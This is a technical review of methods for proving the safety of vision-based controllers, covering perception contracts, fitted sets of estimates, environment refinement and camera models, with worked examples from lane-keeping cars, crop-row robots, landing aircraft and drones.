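*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) starts from a controller that is provably safe when given the ground truth. It divides the state of the environment into percept variables, which the perception component estimates, and latent variables, which it does not, such as the wetness of the road. A configuration consists of the environment's state, the controller's memory if it has one, and the controller's latest command.

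An estimate preserves the invariant in a given configuration if the controller, acting on that estimate, produces a configuration that is still in the invariant. A perception contract is then a relation $C$ such that, for every configuration in the invariant with ground truth $p$, every estimate $z$ with $C(p, z)$ preserves the invariant. For a controller $c$ without memory, and with each time step treated as one move, the condition is

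$$x \in I \ \text{ and }\ C(p(x), z) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x, c(z)) \in I,$$

where $p(x)$ is the part of the state $x$ that perception estimates. If the model $f$ allows several next states, all of them must lie in $I$. Since $C$ does not mention the latent variables, an estimate that it allows must be safe for every value that they can take within the invariant.

The theorem about contracts has four premises.

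- Under perfect perception, the controller and a model of the environment never leave the invariant, and every configuration in the invariant is safe.
- The model simulates the real environment. Each real starting state has a counterpart in the model with the same ground truth, and whenever the real environment changes state, the model has a move that leads from the old counterpart to a counterpart of the new state.
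- $C$ is a perception contract for the invariant. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, call this requirement correctness.
- In every state that the real system can reach, the ground truth and the network's estimate satisfy $C$. This is conformance.

If all four conditions hold, the real system with its network is always safe. The model may include behavior that never happens in reality. For example, it can include skids of any size up to a limit, so nobody has to describe how wet the road is.

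The proof shows, by induction on the number of moves, that every reachable real state has a counterpart in the model that lies in the invariant and has the same ground truth. At the start, the simulation relation gives a counterpart among the model's initial states, all of which are in the invariant. When the environment moves, the model has a matching move that stays in the invariant. When the controller moves, it acts on the network's estimate. Conformance ensures that this estimate satisfies $C$, and correctness ensures that the controller's response then stays in the invariant. The safety property refers only to the percept variables and the controller's memory, which are the same in the real state and its counterpart, so the real state is safe as well.

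Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Refining Perception Contracts* that it is enough to require conformance on a crude superset of the reachable states. This avoids circularity, because the reachable states themselves depend partly on the network. In the lane example, we can require conformance wherever $|x| \le 1$, which covers every state the induction uses.

### What engineers can prove and what they can only test

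Control theory has established methods for proving an invariant under perfect perception, and a constraint solver can check correctness because it involves only the controller, the model and the contract. The other two premises are about the physical world. Engineers can support the simulation premise by measuring how the vehicle moves, but they cannot prove that the model's equations match its motion on a real road.

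Conformance also cannot be proved, but for a different reason. Mitra and colleagues stress that a perception contract relates the network's estimate to the ground truth, which is not part of the image. The contract is therefore not an input-output condition on the network, and tools that verify networks cannot check it. Astorga and colleagues accept that only test results will ever support the premise of conformance.

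A weaker contract is easier to conform to, so we might want the weakest one that is still correct. Every invariant has a largest set of harmless pairs of ground truth and estimate, and every contract is a subset of it. In the lane example, we can define this set in one line. For a real vehicle, the definition quantifies over all speeds and other latent values and includes nonlinear dynamics, so the set may not be expressible in a simple logic. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, automatically generate a similar condition, the weakest assumption on a network's output sequences that keeps the system safe. Every network that would be safe in the system satisfies this assumption. Astorga and colleagues instead look for a simple contract that fits one particular network.

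### Why the invariant must leave room for error

An invariant that works under perfect perception can be useless for a contract. Suppose we prove the lane-keeping car safe by showing that it never moves farther from the centre line, so $|x'| \le |x|$. (This compares two successive states, but it becomes an ordinary invariant if the controller remembers the previous offset.) With perfect perception, the car satisfies this condition easily. For $x > 0$, however, the condition only allows estimates in the range $0 \le z \le 4x$. When the car is 1 centimetre to the left of the line, the estimate must lie between 0 and 4 centimetres. If perception places the car 1 centimetre to the right instead, the controller steers left and the offset grows to 1.5 centimetres. This 2-centimetre error breaks the invariant in the safest part of the lane, and at $x = 0$ any error would break it.

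In 2022, Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, had already noticed that their safe approximations sometimes fitted a vision system badly when the vehicle was at the centre of the lane and aligned with it. Astorga and colleagues solve the problem by relaxing the invariant near the centre:

$$|x'| \le \max(|x|, \rho).$$

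The car may now drift inside the band $|x| \le \rho$, where the permitted errors run from $x - 2\rho$ to $x + 2\rho$. This range always includes errors of $\rho$ in both directions. For $x > \rho$, the permitted errors run from $-x$ to $3x$. The largest symmetric error the car tolerates everywhere is therefore $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, perception may be wrong by 10 centimetres, and the car may drift within 10 centimetres of the centre line. The relaxation does not endanger lane keeping, because the offset still never exceeds the larger of $\rho$ and its starting value.

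### Learning a contract from counterexamples

Astorga and colleagues doubt that people can write contracts by hand for realistic systems, so they built a tool, Perceptor, that synthesises them. Perceptor runs the network on images with known ground truth and pairs each ground truth with the network's estimate. It labels a pair positive if the estimate preserves the invariant and negative if it does not. Two programs then take turns to synthesise the contract.

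The learner builds a decision tree that classifies every labelled pair correctly. The tree's tests compare sums and differences of the variables with constants. The solver, an optimisation program called Gurobi, then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would let the system leave the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to the data with a negative label and builds a new tree. If no such pair exists, the tree is a perception contract, and by construction it accepts all the positive pairs.

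In the lane example, suppose all the initial pairs are positive. The simplest tree accepts everything, and the solver might return the counterexample $x = 1$ and $z = -1$, which leads to an offset of 1.5. The learner could exclude this pair by requiring the error to be at least −1.5, but $x = 1$ and $z = -0.4$ would still be a counterexample, with a resulting offset of 1.2. After further rounds, the learner might arrive at the rule with two cases. It can never reach the exact range, because the boundary $z = 2(x-1)$ has slope 2, while tests on $x$, $z$, $x+z$ and $z-x$ produce only boundaries that are vertical, horizontal or of slope ±1. The procedure is also not guaranteed to stop, because there are infinitely many possible counterexamples.

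Gurobi can also make errors because it approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers. It sometimes returns a spurious counterexample, a pair that the tree already rejects, so Perceptor uses a second solver, Z3, to detect these. When Gurobi produces only spurious counterexamples, Astorga and colleagues treat the contract as safe, though they acknowledge that "technically, we have not proven the contract to be safe". Their results do not separate these contracts from the fully proved ones, so an unknown share of the reported contracts are very plausibly correct but not proven to be.

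### A lane-tracking car and a crop-row robot

The main experiment used a simulated electric car, the Polaris GEM e2, which had to stay in a lane 4 metres wide. LaneNet, a neural lane detector, estimated the car's distance $d$ from the centre line and its heading error $\psi$, and a standard steering controller acted on both 20 times per second. The invariant required

$$V(d', \psi') \le \max(V(d, \psi), \rho), \qquad V(d, \psi) = \sqrt{d^2 + \psi^2},$$

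with $d$ in metres, $\psi$ in radians and $\rho$ either 0 (strict) or 1 (relaxed). The car started within 1.2 metres of the centre line and within 15 degrees of its direction, so $V$ was at most 1.23 at the start. Under either version it can then never exceed 1.23, and the car stays well clear of the lane boundaries at 2 metres.

Astorga and colleagues collected 24,144 pairs from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They divided the range of offsets and headings into 40 regions and synthesised a separate contract for each. They called a region safe if every training image in it preserved the invariant, and unsafe otherwise. In an unsafe region, the contract had to cover only the images that preserved the invariant. Some contracts could refer only to the errors in distance and heading, while others could use the true and estimated values of both.

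The second system was a robot that drives at 0.2 metres per second between rows of crops 76 centimetres apart. It had different dynamics and used a different network, ResNet-18, trained on 7,733 pairs from five kinds of plant field. To avoid hitting the plants or losing sight of the row, it must stay within 38 centimetres of the middle and within 30 degrees of the row's direction. Its invariant uses another function $V$, and working through the formula gives limits of 36.5 centimetres and 29.3 degrees, so the proof succeeds by a small margin.

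| System and invariant | Quantities | Safe regions with a contract | Seconds per region | Unsafe regions with a contract | Seconds per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, strict, 2.8 m/s | 2 | 18 of 22 | 577 | 13 of 18 | 378 |
| Car, strict, 2.8 m/s | 4 | 19 of 22 | 1,035 | 12 of 18 | 962 |
| Car, relaxed, 2.8 m/s | 2 | 30 of 30 | 72 | 8 of 10 | 175 |
| Car, relaxed, 2.8 m/s | 4 | 26 of 30 | 97 | 7 of 10 | 100 |
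| Car, relaxed, 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | 2 | 28 of 30 | 252 | 8 of 10 | 664 |
| Car, relaxed, 2.5 to 3.0 m/s | 4 | 30 of 30 | 321 | 10 of 10 | 872 |
| Robot, relaxed | 2 | 14 of 14 | 5 | 4 of 11 | 257 |
| Robot, relaxed | 4 | 14 of 14 | 3 | 11 of 11 | 1,110 |

For the car, Perceptor found a contract in 209 of 240 attempts. (For the relaxed case with four quantities and constant speed, the paper's text gives 30 out of 30, but its table gives 26, which agrees with the total of 33 out of 40 regions reported elsewhere in the paper.) Relaxing the invariant made eight more regions safe and, with two quantities, cut the time per safe region from almost ten minutes to just over one. The robot's unsafe regions show that the true values can matter, because two pairs with the same errors can have different labels if the robot is in different places, and a tree given only the errors cannot distinguish them.

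One of the published contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres to the left of the centre line and points slightly towards it. Let $y$ and $\theta$ be the true position and heading. The estimates $d$ and $\psi$ have the opposite sign, so $e_d = y + d$ and $e_\psi = \theta + \psi$ are the two errors, and positive errors make the car steer away from the centre. In this notation the contract reads:

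- if $e_d + e_\psi \ge 0.163$, then $e_d + e_\psi < 0.415$ and $y + \theta - \psi \ge 0.859$;
- otherwise, $e_\psi < 0.132$.

As in the small example, the permitted errors are lopsided. Neither error has a lower limit, so LaneNet may overestimate the car's distance from the centre by any amount. This is reasonable because the steering angle has a maximum and the car moves only about 14 centimetres per step.

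The contract also rejects some harmless estimates. Suppose the car is 0.9 metres from the centre with $\theta = -0.13$, and LaneNet estimates the heading correctly but puts the distance at 0.6 metres. The errors add up to 0.3 and $y + \theta - \psi$ is 0.64, so the pair violates the contract. Yet at 2.8 metres per second, the controller would still bring the car closer to the centre, $V$ would fall from 0.909 to 0.896, and even the strict invariant would hold.

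### Performance on new images

To test the contracts, Astorga and colleagues recorded 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds with the car and 400 runs of 10 seconds with the robot. They measured "precision", their term for the percentage of pairs that a contract classifies correctly, by accepting those that preserve the invariant and rejecting the rest.

| Quantities and regions | Car, strict | Car, relaxed | Robot, relaxed |
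|---|---|---|---|
| 2, safe | 90.44% | 99.91% | 100% |
| 2, unsafe | 90.72% | 79.59% | 83.33% |
| 4, safe | 91.58% | 99.89% | 100% |
| 4, unsafe | 53.58% | 88.57% | 99.49% |

A correct contract accepts only pairs that preserve the invariant, so all its mistakes are false alarms. The 53.58% therefore means that these contracts rejected harmless estimates in almost half of the test pairs. The figures near 100% in safe regions are less impressive, because almost every estimate there is harmless and a rule that accepted everything would also score highly. They do show that the solver's counterexamples did not make the contracts too strict to use.

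Precision does not measure how often the network satisfies the contract. When a contract rejects a dangerous estimate, this counts as a success for the contract, even though the network violated the contract by producing that estimate. A contract could therefore score 100% in a region where LaneNet always violates it.

The conformance premise is false for the complete car, so the theorem does not certify it. Astorga and colleagues say that with their current networks, both systems are "evidently not safe". When the car is near the edge of the road and faces outwards, LaneNet often fails and the controller steers off the road, as some of the training images show. We also cannot apply the theorem to the safe regions alone without first showing that the car never drives from a safe region into an unsafe one. The invariant does not ensure this, because it limits only the combined size of offset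 and heading error.

Astorga and colleagues also compared their contracts with the approximate abstractions of Hsieh, Li and colleagues, which describe the permitted estimates in each region with one simple shape, such as a ball. The comparison used the relaxed invariant at constant speed, with training images from one road and test images from three.

| | Contracts, 2 quantities | Contracts, 4 quantities | Approximate abstractions |
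|---|---|---|---|
| Regions solved | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Seconds per region | 94 | 98 | 5 |
| Harmless training pairs included, safe regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.68% |
| Harmless training pairs included, unsafe regions | 100% | 100% | 50.94% |
| Precision on test images, safe regions | 99.90% | 99.89% | 96.44% |
| Precision on test images, unsafe regions | 96.40% | 96.61% | 56.83% |

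The abstractions are much faster to compute and do almost as well as the contracts in safe regions. They do worse in unsafe regions, apparently because the harmless estimates there don't fit into one ball. The comparison slightly favors the contracts, because their averages leave out the regions where synthesis failed. But this doesn't explain the gap, since the contracts with two quantities still reach 77% if we count the two missing unsafe regions as zero.

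### Can tests stand in for a proof of conformance?

The contract replaces an unprovable claim about the car with an unprovable claim about LaneNet, but Astorga and colleagues say the new claim is much easier to test. On a test track with extra position sensors, engineers can check each estimate and its ground truth against the contract. Each check took 0.003 seconds on average.

Such a check is also stricter than watching whether the car stays in its lane. In one simulated image, the car was in the rightmost of three lanes and pointed towards the middle one, but LaneNet detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one. As a result, the car kept its heading instead of steering right. This did not violate the invariant at low speed, though it would have at a higher speed, so someone who monitored only the invariant during a slow drive would have missed the error. The estimate violates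 the contract at any speed, because the contract has to hold for all speeds in the model. This seems to me the best argument for contracts as a testing tool, whatever one thinks of the theorem.

Tests can also yield a number. Li, Yang and colleagues define the conformance measure $p$ as the probability that the estimate obeys the contract when someone draws a state and an environment at random. If a fraction $\hat p$ of $n$ samples obeys it, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

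$$p \;\ge\; \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose engineers test a contract on 24,144 fresh images, as many as the car's training set contained, and find no violation. With 99% confidence, the formula gives $p \ge 0.990$, which allows a violation every 5 seconds on average at 20 images per second. When a test finds no failures, an exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound, here $p \ge 0.9998$, or one violation in roughly four minutes. This is a good result for a lane detector, but the induction requires the detector to conform to the contract at every step.

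Both bounds require a contract chosen before the test, so the images used to choose it cannot also be used to test it. They also apply only to the distribution the engineers sampled. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, warn against reading such a percentage as the probability that the system is safe, unless one knows how the test distribution relates to real driving. If the violations cluster in one kind of curve, the average violation rate over all roads is a poor estimate of the rate for a car in such a curve.

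A contract violation does not necessarily cause an accident. In the small example, let $x = 1$ and let perception report −0.2, an error of −1.2. The car moves to 1.1, outside the invariant, but a correct estimate at the next step brings it back to 0.55. If the lane boundary is at 2 metres, the car stays in its lane throughout. The theorem does not cover this case, because its guarantee no longer holds once a single estimate breaks the contract. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, criticise contract-based methods in general because they cannot quantify how safe a system is if its contracts are not met. I don't think contracts alone can solve this problem. Watson and colleagues use probabilities of perception errors instead.

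### Contracts learned from too few images

A correct contract that Perceptor fitted to a few thousand images remains correct on new ones, but the network may not conform to it. The solver checks every pair that the contract accepts, including pairs that never occurred in the data, so a lack of data cannot make a correct contract accept a dangerous estimate. Some of the network's estimates outside the contract are harmless, like the distance of 0.6 metres above, and more training images would lead the learner to accept them. Others are dangerous, and these are faults in the network.

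The test drives partly support this reply, since the relaxed contracts gave few false alarms in safe regions, including on roads with different colours and textures. But the training and test images came from the same simulator. A real camera with dirt on its lens could produce kinds of error found in neither set, and after deployment there is usually no ground truth to show that the contract no longer holds.

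### "Always" and "eventually"

Contracts preserve invariants, so they suit requirements of the form "always", but they do not by themselves ensure progress. For $x > 0$, the earlier condition $|x'| \le |x|$ allows all estimates from 0 to $4x$, so a broken perception component that always outputs 0 satisfies the contract. The controller then never steers, and a car that starts 0.9 metres from the centre line stays there, violating the requirement "eventually within 0.1 metres of the centre".

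We can repair this by requiring a minimum amount of progress. Outside the central band of 0.1 metres, the offset must shrink by at least 1 centimetre per step, and once inside the band, the car must stay there. A car that starts within 1 metre of the centre then reaches the band after at most 90 steps. For $x > 0.1$, the estimate must now lie between 0.02 and $4x - 0.02$, which rules out a constant estimate of 0. The symmetric error that the car tolerates falls only from 10 centimetres to 8. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) develop this idea for continuous time in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* and prove that a system converges to a target set.

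The requirement can also include a deadline. If the controller's memory includes a timer, "the car stops within 5 seconds" becomes the invariant that the timer never passes 5 seconds while the car is moving. However, because a contract relates only the ground truth to the estimate, it has to work for every value of the timer, including 4.9 seconds. It would therefore forbid an error that delays the stop by half a second, even when the car has plenty of time left. Letting the contract mention the timer removes this restriction but gives the learner a larger space to search. Astorga and colleagues tested no requirements of this kind and left temporal properties beyond safety to future work.

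## Fitting set-valued approximations to data, requirements and environments

The decision trees of Astorga and colleagues can take almost any shape. A simpler approach fixes the shape in advance and fits only a few numbers. It replaces the camera and the network with a map $M$ from each true state to a set of estimates, and lets perception return any member of that set:

$$x(t+1) \in \{\, f(x(t), c(z)) : z \in M(x(t)) \,\}.$$

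As with contracts, a safety proof for this simplified system carries over to the real one if $M(x)$ always contains the network's output.

The hard part is choosing the sets. If $M(x)$ contains all possible estimates, it includes the network's actual estimate, but no proof succeeds because the controller could receive anything. Restricting $M(x)$ to the true value makes the proof as easy as with perfect perception, but the network's output is almost never in the set. Sometimes no choice in between works, and engineers have to change the controller or claim safety for fewer environments.

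### Sets sized by what the controller tolerates

In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues built such maps in three steps for the lane-tracking car and the crop-row robot that Astorga and colleagues later reused.

1. Divide the states into cells by offset and heading.
2. In each cell, run the network on images with known ground truth $z^*$, and fit a linear function $Az^* + b$ to its outputs. This function is the centre of the set and captures the network's average bias.
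3. Over all states in the cell, find the shortest distance from the centre to an estimate that would take the system out of its invariant. The set is a ball around the centre with a radius $r$ just below this distance:

$$R(z^*) = \{\, z : \lVert z - (Az^* + b)\rVert \le r \,\}.$$

For the earlier car, with $x' = x - 0.5z$ and the invariant $|x| \le 1$, the safe estimates lie between $2(x-1)$ and $2(x+1)$. Suppose that in the cell $0.5 \le x \le 1$ the network's average estimate is $0.9x + 0.2$. This line is $2.2 - 1.1x$ above the lower limit and $1.8 + 1.1x$ below the upper one. The smallest distance is 1.1, at $x = 1$, so the radius is just under 1.1 metres. If we split the cell at 0.75, the inner half gets a radius of almost 1.375 metres because it excludes the worst state. Finer cells also let the linear function fit the network's average estimates more closely.

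The data determine only where the set lies. Its size depends on the controller and the invariant, not on how widely the network's outputs scatter. The map is therefore safe by construction, but it may leave out real outputs. Hsieh and colleagues also inserted the map into the C code of the controller and the vehicle model, and verified the invariant there with CBMC, a program checker. This is useful because code can differ from the mathematics behind it. For example, the steering formula divides by the speed, and the code calls a different arctangent function to avoid dividing by zero.

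The remaining task is to measure coverage, the fraction of real outputs that lie in the sets. For the car, Hsieh and colleagues used grids of 40, 80 and 160 cells and took 4.5 to 18 minutes to compute each map for three types of road. On the finest grid, coverage exceeded 90% in several cells. With at least 300 test images per cell, the true coverage of any single cell is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured value, with 90% confidence. Using the union bound to cover all 160 cells together at the same confidence widens this margin to 11 points.

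Coverage was close to zero near the lane centre, because the strict invariant, under which the tracking error may never grow, leaves almost no room for error there. The crop-row robot had a band of such cells, because its error function is zero along a curve of offsets and headings rather than at a single point. When Hsieh and colleagues replaced the car's invariant with a fixed upper limit on the tracking error, the low coverage at the centre disappeared. It remained in two corners of the grid, where the car is far from the centre and points further outwards. The comparison shows that the low coverage at the centre was an artefact of the proof, while the low coverage in the corners reflects a real weakness in the system.

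Hsieh and colleagues also drove the simulated car with estimates drawn at random from the coarsest map. Over 50 runs of 3 seconds, the average tracking error was close to the error with the real network. But an average over short runs gives little information about rare estimates outside the sets, which could invalidate the proof.

### Changing the controller instead

If the network's outputs don't fit into the safe sets, a different controller may tolerate them. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, fit the map and the controller together. They first choose controller parameters that are safe if perception is perfect. They then use the VerifAI toolkit to search for simulated runs in which the real perception component causes a violation. They cluster the data from these runs, draw the smallest box around the states in each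 cluster, and fit linear lower and upper bounds to the estimates in that cluster. Finally, they choose new controller parameters for the resulting map and repeat the search.

In a lane-keeping task, the car had to stay within 1 metre of the centre and come within 0.3 metres of it in 4 seconds. The steering command was $p_1\theta + p_2\hat d$, where $\theta$ is the heading relative to the road, measured accurately with a compass, and $\hat d$ is the camera's estimate of the offset. The initial parameters were $p_1 = -0.5$ and $p_2 = -0.8$. After 11 counterexamples they were −3.93 and −0.63, so the new controller relies mainly on the heading. In a poster of the same title, Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia report that this took five rounds.

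The second task was to brake for traffic cones without being hit from behind. A neural network detected the cones, and the size of the detection box gave the distance. The controller relied on this distance only when it was below a threshold $p_1$. Until then, it just slowed the car to a moderate speed. With a threshold of 25 metres, the estimated distance sometimes fell below the threshold while the cones were still far away, and the car braked so early that the car behind ran into it. In a later round, all remaining counterexamples involved a broken-down car similar in colour to the cones. After 40 counterexamples, the threshold had fallen to 16.5 metres and the search found no more violations.

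These maps use very little data, because they describe perception only where its errors have caused trouble. Outside the boxes, the map assumes an error of zero. Ghosh and colleagues say that they do not aim for guaranteed over-approximations, and that a failed search for counterexamples does not always mean that the controller is safe. I therefore think Mitra and colleagues are too generous when they describe the maps as over-approximations that give formal guarantees. A new controller may also be sensitive to errors that never harmed the old one, and the map contains these only if the search happens to find them. Ghosh and colleagues end up with a better controller, but they lack the proof for the map and the measured gap between map and network that Hsieh and colleagues have.

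### Removing environments until the proof succeeds

Hsieh and colleagues found that coverage rose when they tested the same kind of map only on two-lane roads, because the network's outputs vary less there. Li, Yang and colleagues use this effect in their algorithm, DaRePC, which first fits the sets to the data and then checks safety. If the check fails, it excludes some of the environments. The algorithm needs a nominal environment in which the system is safe from at least one starting state.

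1. Sample states and environments, run the perception component on them, and fit a centre by regression. Then fit a radius, which may vary with the state, so that the sets contain a chosen fraction of the outputs.
2. Compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at each time if perception returns anything in these sets.
3. If the reachable set always stays within the requirement, accept these starting states.
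4. If at some time it lies entirely outside the requirement, report the starting states and environments as a counterexample.
5. If it lies partly outside, split the starting states into smaller groups, remove some environments, fit the sets again and repeat.

A partial overlap can occur because the group of starting states is too large, so that the calculation lumps together very different runs, or because perception is too unreliable in some of the environments. Splitting the group solves the first problem, and removing those environments solves the second. The published pseudocode always does both, so it may discard an environment that could have been kept with a finer split.

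Li, Yang and colleagues prove that the algorithm terminates under two main assumptions: the fitted sets converge to the network's actual outputs as the environments shrink towards the nominal one, and the system satisfies or violates the requirement with some margin. The safety theorem also seems to require each new map to lie within the previous ones, because the algorithm does not recheck starting states that passed under an earlier map. The pseudocode does not enforce this condition and regression does not ensure it, although the maps after zero, three and six reductions were nested in a test with 80,000 samples. Checking all starting states against the final map would remove the need for the condition.

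### Sun glare, fog and a narrow approach

In the main experiment, a simulated aircraft lands using a camera. It starts its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees and 10 metres per second. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of successively smaller boxes or abort the landing. The environment has two parameters. Ambient light intensity ranges from 0.2 to 1.2, with a nominal value of 1.0, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway ranges from −0.1 to 0.6 radians, with a nominal value of 0.

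DaRePC removed much of the range with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a less predictable region, with light between 0.95 and 1.1 and a sun angle between 0.25 and 0.4 radians (14 to 23 degrees), where the ambient light is almost nominal but glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find its points. At the same sun angles, the algorithm kept environments with ambient light between 0.4 and 0.6 because the sun compensates for the dim light, so separate limits on light and sun angle could not describe this domain.

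The second system is a drone that flies through a series of gates. It estimates its position with a particle filter, which makes many guesses and keeps those that match the camera image. The environment varies in fog and darkness, and the algorithm kept a roughly ball-shaped region around clear, bright conditions.

| | Aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Required share of estimates inside the sets | 90% | 70% |
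| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
| Share inside the sets, fitting data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share inside the sets, simulated runs in the domain | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Violations in runs within the domain | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 |
| Violations in runs outside the domain | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The contract theorem requires every estimate to lie in its set, so it does not apply to either system. For the aircraft, 98.6% of the estimates did, but about 410 of 30,000 fell outside, an average of 14 per landing. Only one of the 30 landings left the computed reachable set, and it still met the requirement, probably because the aircraft reacts slowly and a single bad estimate hardly moves it.

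The estimate from the drone's particle filter depends on earlier images as well as the current one, so the same position can produce different errors after a sharp turn and after a straight flight. A map from the current state alone has to cover both errors. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore sampled along the planned path, so the data are realistic for that path but not necessarily for another.

### Errors that still let the system converge

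The invariants discussed so far keep a system from getting worse. Li, Ji and colleagues want it to reach a target set, so they use a Lyapunov function. This is a function $V$ of the state that acts like a measure of remaining error and must fall along every trajectory. A Lyapunov perception contract is a map $M$ that contains the network's outputs for all states and environments considered, and that satisfies

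$$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, z) \le -W(x) \qquad \text{for every } z \in M(x),$$

where $f$ now gives the rate of change of the state, and $W$ is positive outside the target set. The left-hand side is the rate at which $V$ changes if perception returns $z$.

For a continuous version of the small car, let $\dot x = -0.5z$ and $V = x^2/2$. Then $V$ changes at the rate $-0.5xz$. Suppose the car is at $x > 0$ and perception reads too low by $\varepsilon$, so that $z = x - \varepsilon$. If we require $V$ to fall by at least 0.001 per second, we get

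$$0.5\,x(x - \varepsilon) \ge 0.001, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \le x - \frac{0.002}{x}.$$

Perception may read almost a metre too low at 1 metre from the centre, but only 8 centimetres too low at 10 centimetres, and near the centre no error is small enough. The target therefore has to be a set, such as the band $|x| \le 0.1$, rather than a single point. Readings that are too high do no harm in this model, because a controller that reacts continuously never overshoots. A real controller acts on each estimate for a short time and can overshoot, so the continuous contract is too lenient for slow update rates.

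Convergence also helps the system recover from a contract violation. A bad estimate may raise $V$ briefly, but $V$ falls again once the estimates satisfy the contract, provided the system is still in the region where the condition holds.

In the landing study, the target is the set of states with $V \le 6.48$, which keeps the aircraft within 3.6 metres of its reference path. The network estimates only position, since gyroscopes measure orientation. After fitting the sets as before, the algorithm divides the states into small cells. It then uses CROWN, a tool that propagates linear bounds through a calculation, to compute an upper bound on the rate of change of $V$ in each cell. If the bound is not negative everywhere outside the target, the algorithm removes environments and tries again.

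Li, Ji and colleagues applied the algorithm to rendered images with the same ranges of light and sun as before, and to Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow. It found a contract and an irregularly shaped domain for both. The Google Earth result shows that the method is not limited to one artificial runway, although the snow is a parameter between 0 and 0.4, not real winter conditions. The definition again requires all outputs to lie in the sets, but the fitting step ensures this only for a chosen fraction of them.

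Stability does not guarantee that the aircraft will reach the target set before it lands. The study requires $V$ to fall by at least 0.001 per second outside the target. An aircraft that is 4 metres off its path but correctly oriented has $V = 8$, so it could take up to 1,520 seconds to reach the target set, while the whole approach takes 230 seconds. The real aircraft probably converges much faster. Using a larger $W$ could prove this, but would also reduce the permitted error. For a landing, it is more useful that an aircraft that starts within the target set stays there.

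### What an operator can do with such a domain

These domains may seem circular, because the algorithm discards every environment where the proof fails and then reports that the proof succeeds in the rest. The termination theorem allows an extreme form of this, since a tiny region around the nominal environment would satisfy it. A domain is informative only if it is reasonably large and the system behaves differently inside it than outside.

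The simulated runs support the landing and drone domains on the latter point, with no violations in 50 runs inside the domains and 27 violations in 30 runs outside them. Thirty safe landings are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% at 95% confidence, and the two safe landings outside the domain show that the algorithm also removes some harmless environments. The samples that guided the removal were also used to fit the sets, so the fresh runs are better evidence than the 92.4%. I find the glare pocket the most convincing result because it is a specific fault with a physical explanation, and engineers can use it to decide which images to add to the training data.

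Mitra and colleagues stress that it must be possible to tell during operation whether the system is inside its domain or about to leave it. The sun's angle to a runway is easy to calculate from the date and time, but an ambient light of 0.95 is a simulator setting that someone would have to relate to a light meter reading. The domain also gives no information about conditions that the study did not vary, such as a wet runway. Changes in the environment during the approach are less of a problem as long as they stay within the domain, because the sets cover every environment in it at every step.

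The starting states limit the landing guarantee even more than the lighting does. The successful proof covers heights between 118 and 122 metres and speeds between 9.99 and 10.01 metres per second, but no pilot or autopilot can hold a speed to within a centimetre per second in wind. When Li, Yang and colleagues widened the heights to between 100 and 140 metres, and the range of starting distances from 10 to 30 metres, the algorithm returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulated runs from it violated the requirement. For now, the map of safe lighting is more useful for improving the detector than for deciding whether to land.

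## Proofs that replace the camera with a model

Perception contracts and fitted sets of estimates treat the perception network as a black box. Another approach keeps the network in the proof and replaces the camera $g$ with a model $\hat g$ that a verifier can calculate with:

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t),\, c(h(\hat g(x(t), w(t))))\big), \qquad w(t) \in W.$$

Here $W$ is a set of image variations, such as different lighting, though some models include no variations. In several of these systems, a single network turns the image into a control action, so it combines $h$ and $c$. The proof shows that the modelled loop is safe for every starting state in a given set and every sequence of variations from $W$. The real loop is then also safe from those starting states if, at every time step, the model can produce the image that the camera takes.

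### Geometric cameras

A pinhole camera maps a point with sideways offset $X$, height $Y$ and depth $Z$ to image coordinates that depend on $X/Z$ and $Y/Z$. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses this model for an aircraft that lands using a camera. It represents the runway as two edge lines, 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart. A pixel is 1 if an edge line passes through it and 0 otherwise.

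Many network verifiers accept only networks of ReLU units, which compute $\max(x, 0)$. Such networks are piecewise linear, so they cannot exactly compute a pinhole camera's division by depth. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the state with the image positions of a runway line's two end points, plus one product term, instead of the aircraft's position and pitch. Whether the line crosses the edge of a pixel then depends only on the signs of four linear expressions. ReLU units can compare signs, because $a$ and $b$ have the same sign exactly when $|a+b| = |a| + |b|$, and $|x| = \max(x,0) + \max(-x,0)$. A network with hand-set weights can therefore reproduce the pinhole image exactly. The dynamics must now include the division, because they describe how the end points move across the image.

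The experiment used images of 16 × 16 pixels, so the camera network needed about 35,000 units for the two lines. The controller had two layers of 128 units. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes and checked that the controller's command varied little enough within each cube. Each cube took 76 seconds to check on average, so checking all of them would take about 86 hours. The published timings cover 100 random cubes and the first 500. The safety check covered the next 20 steps, or two seconds of flight.

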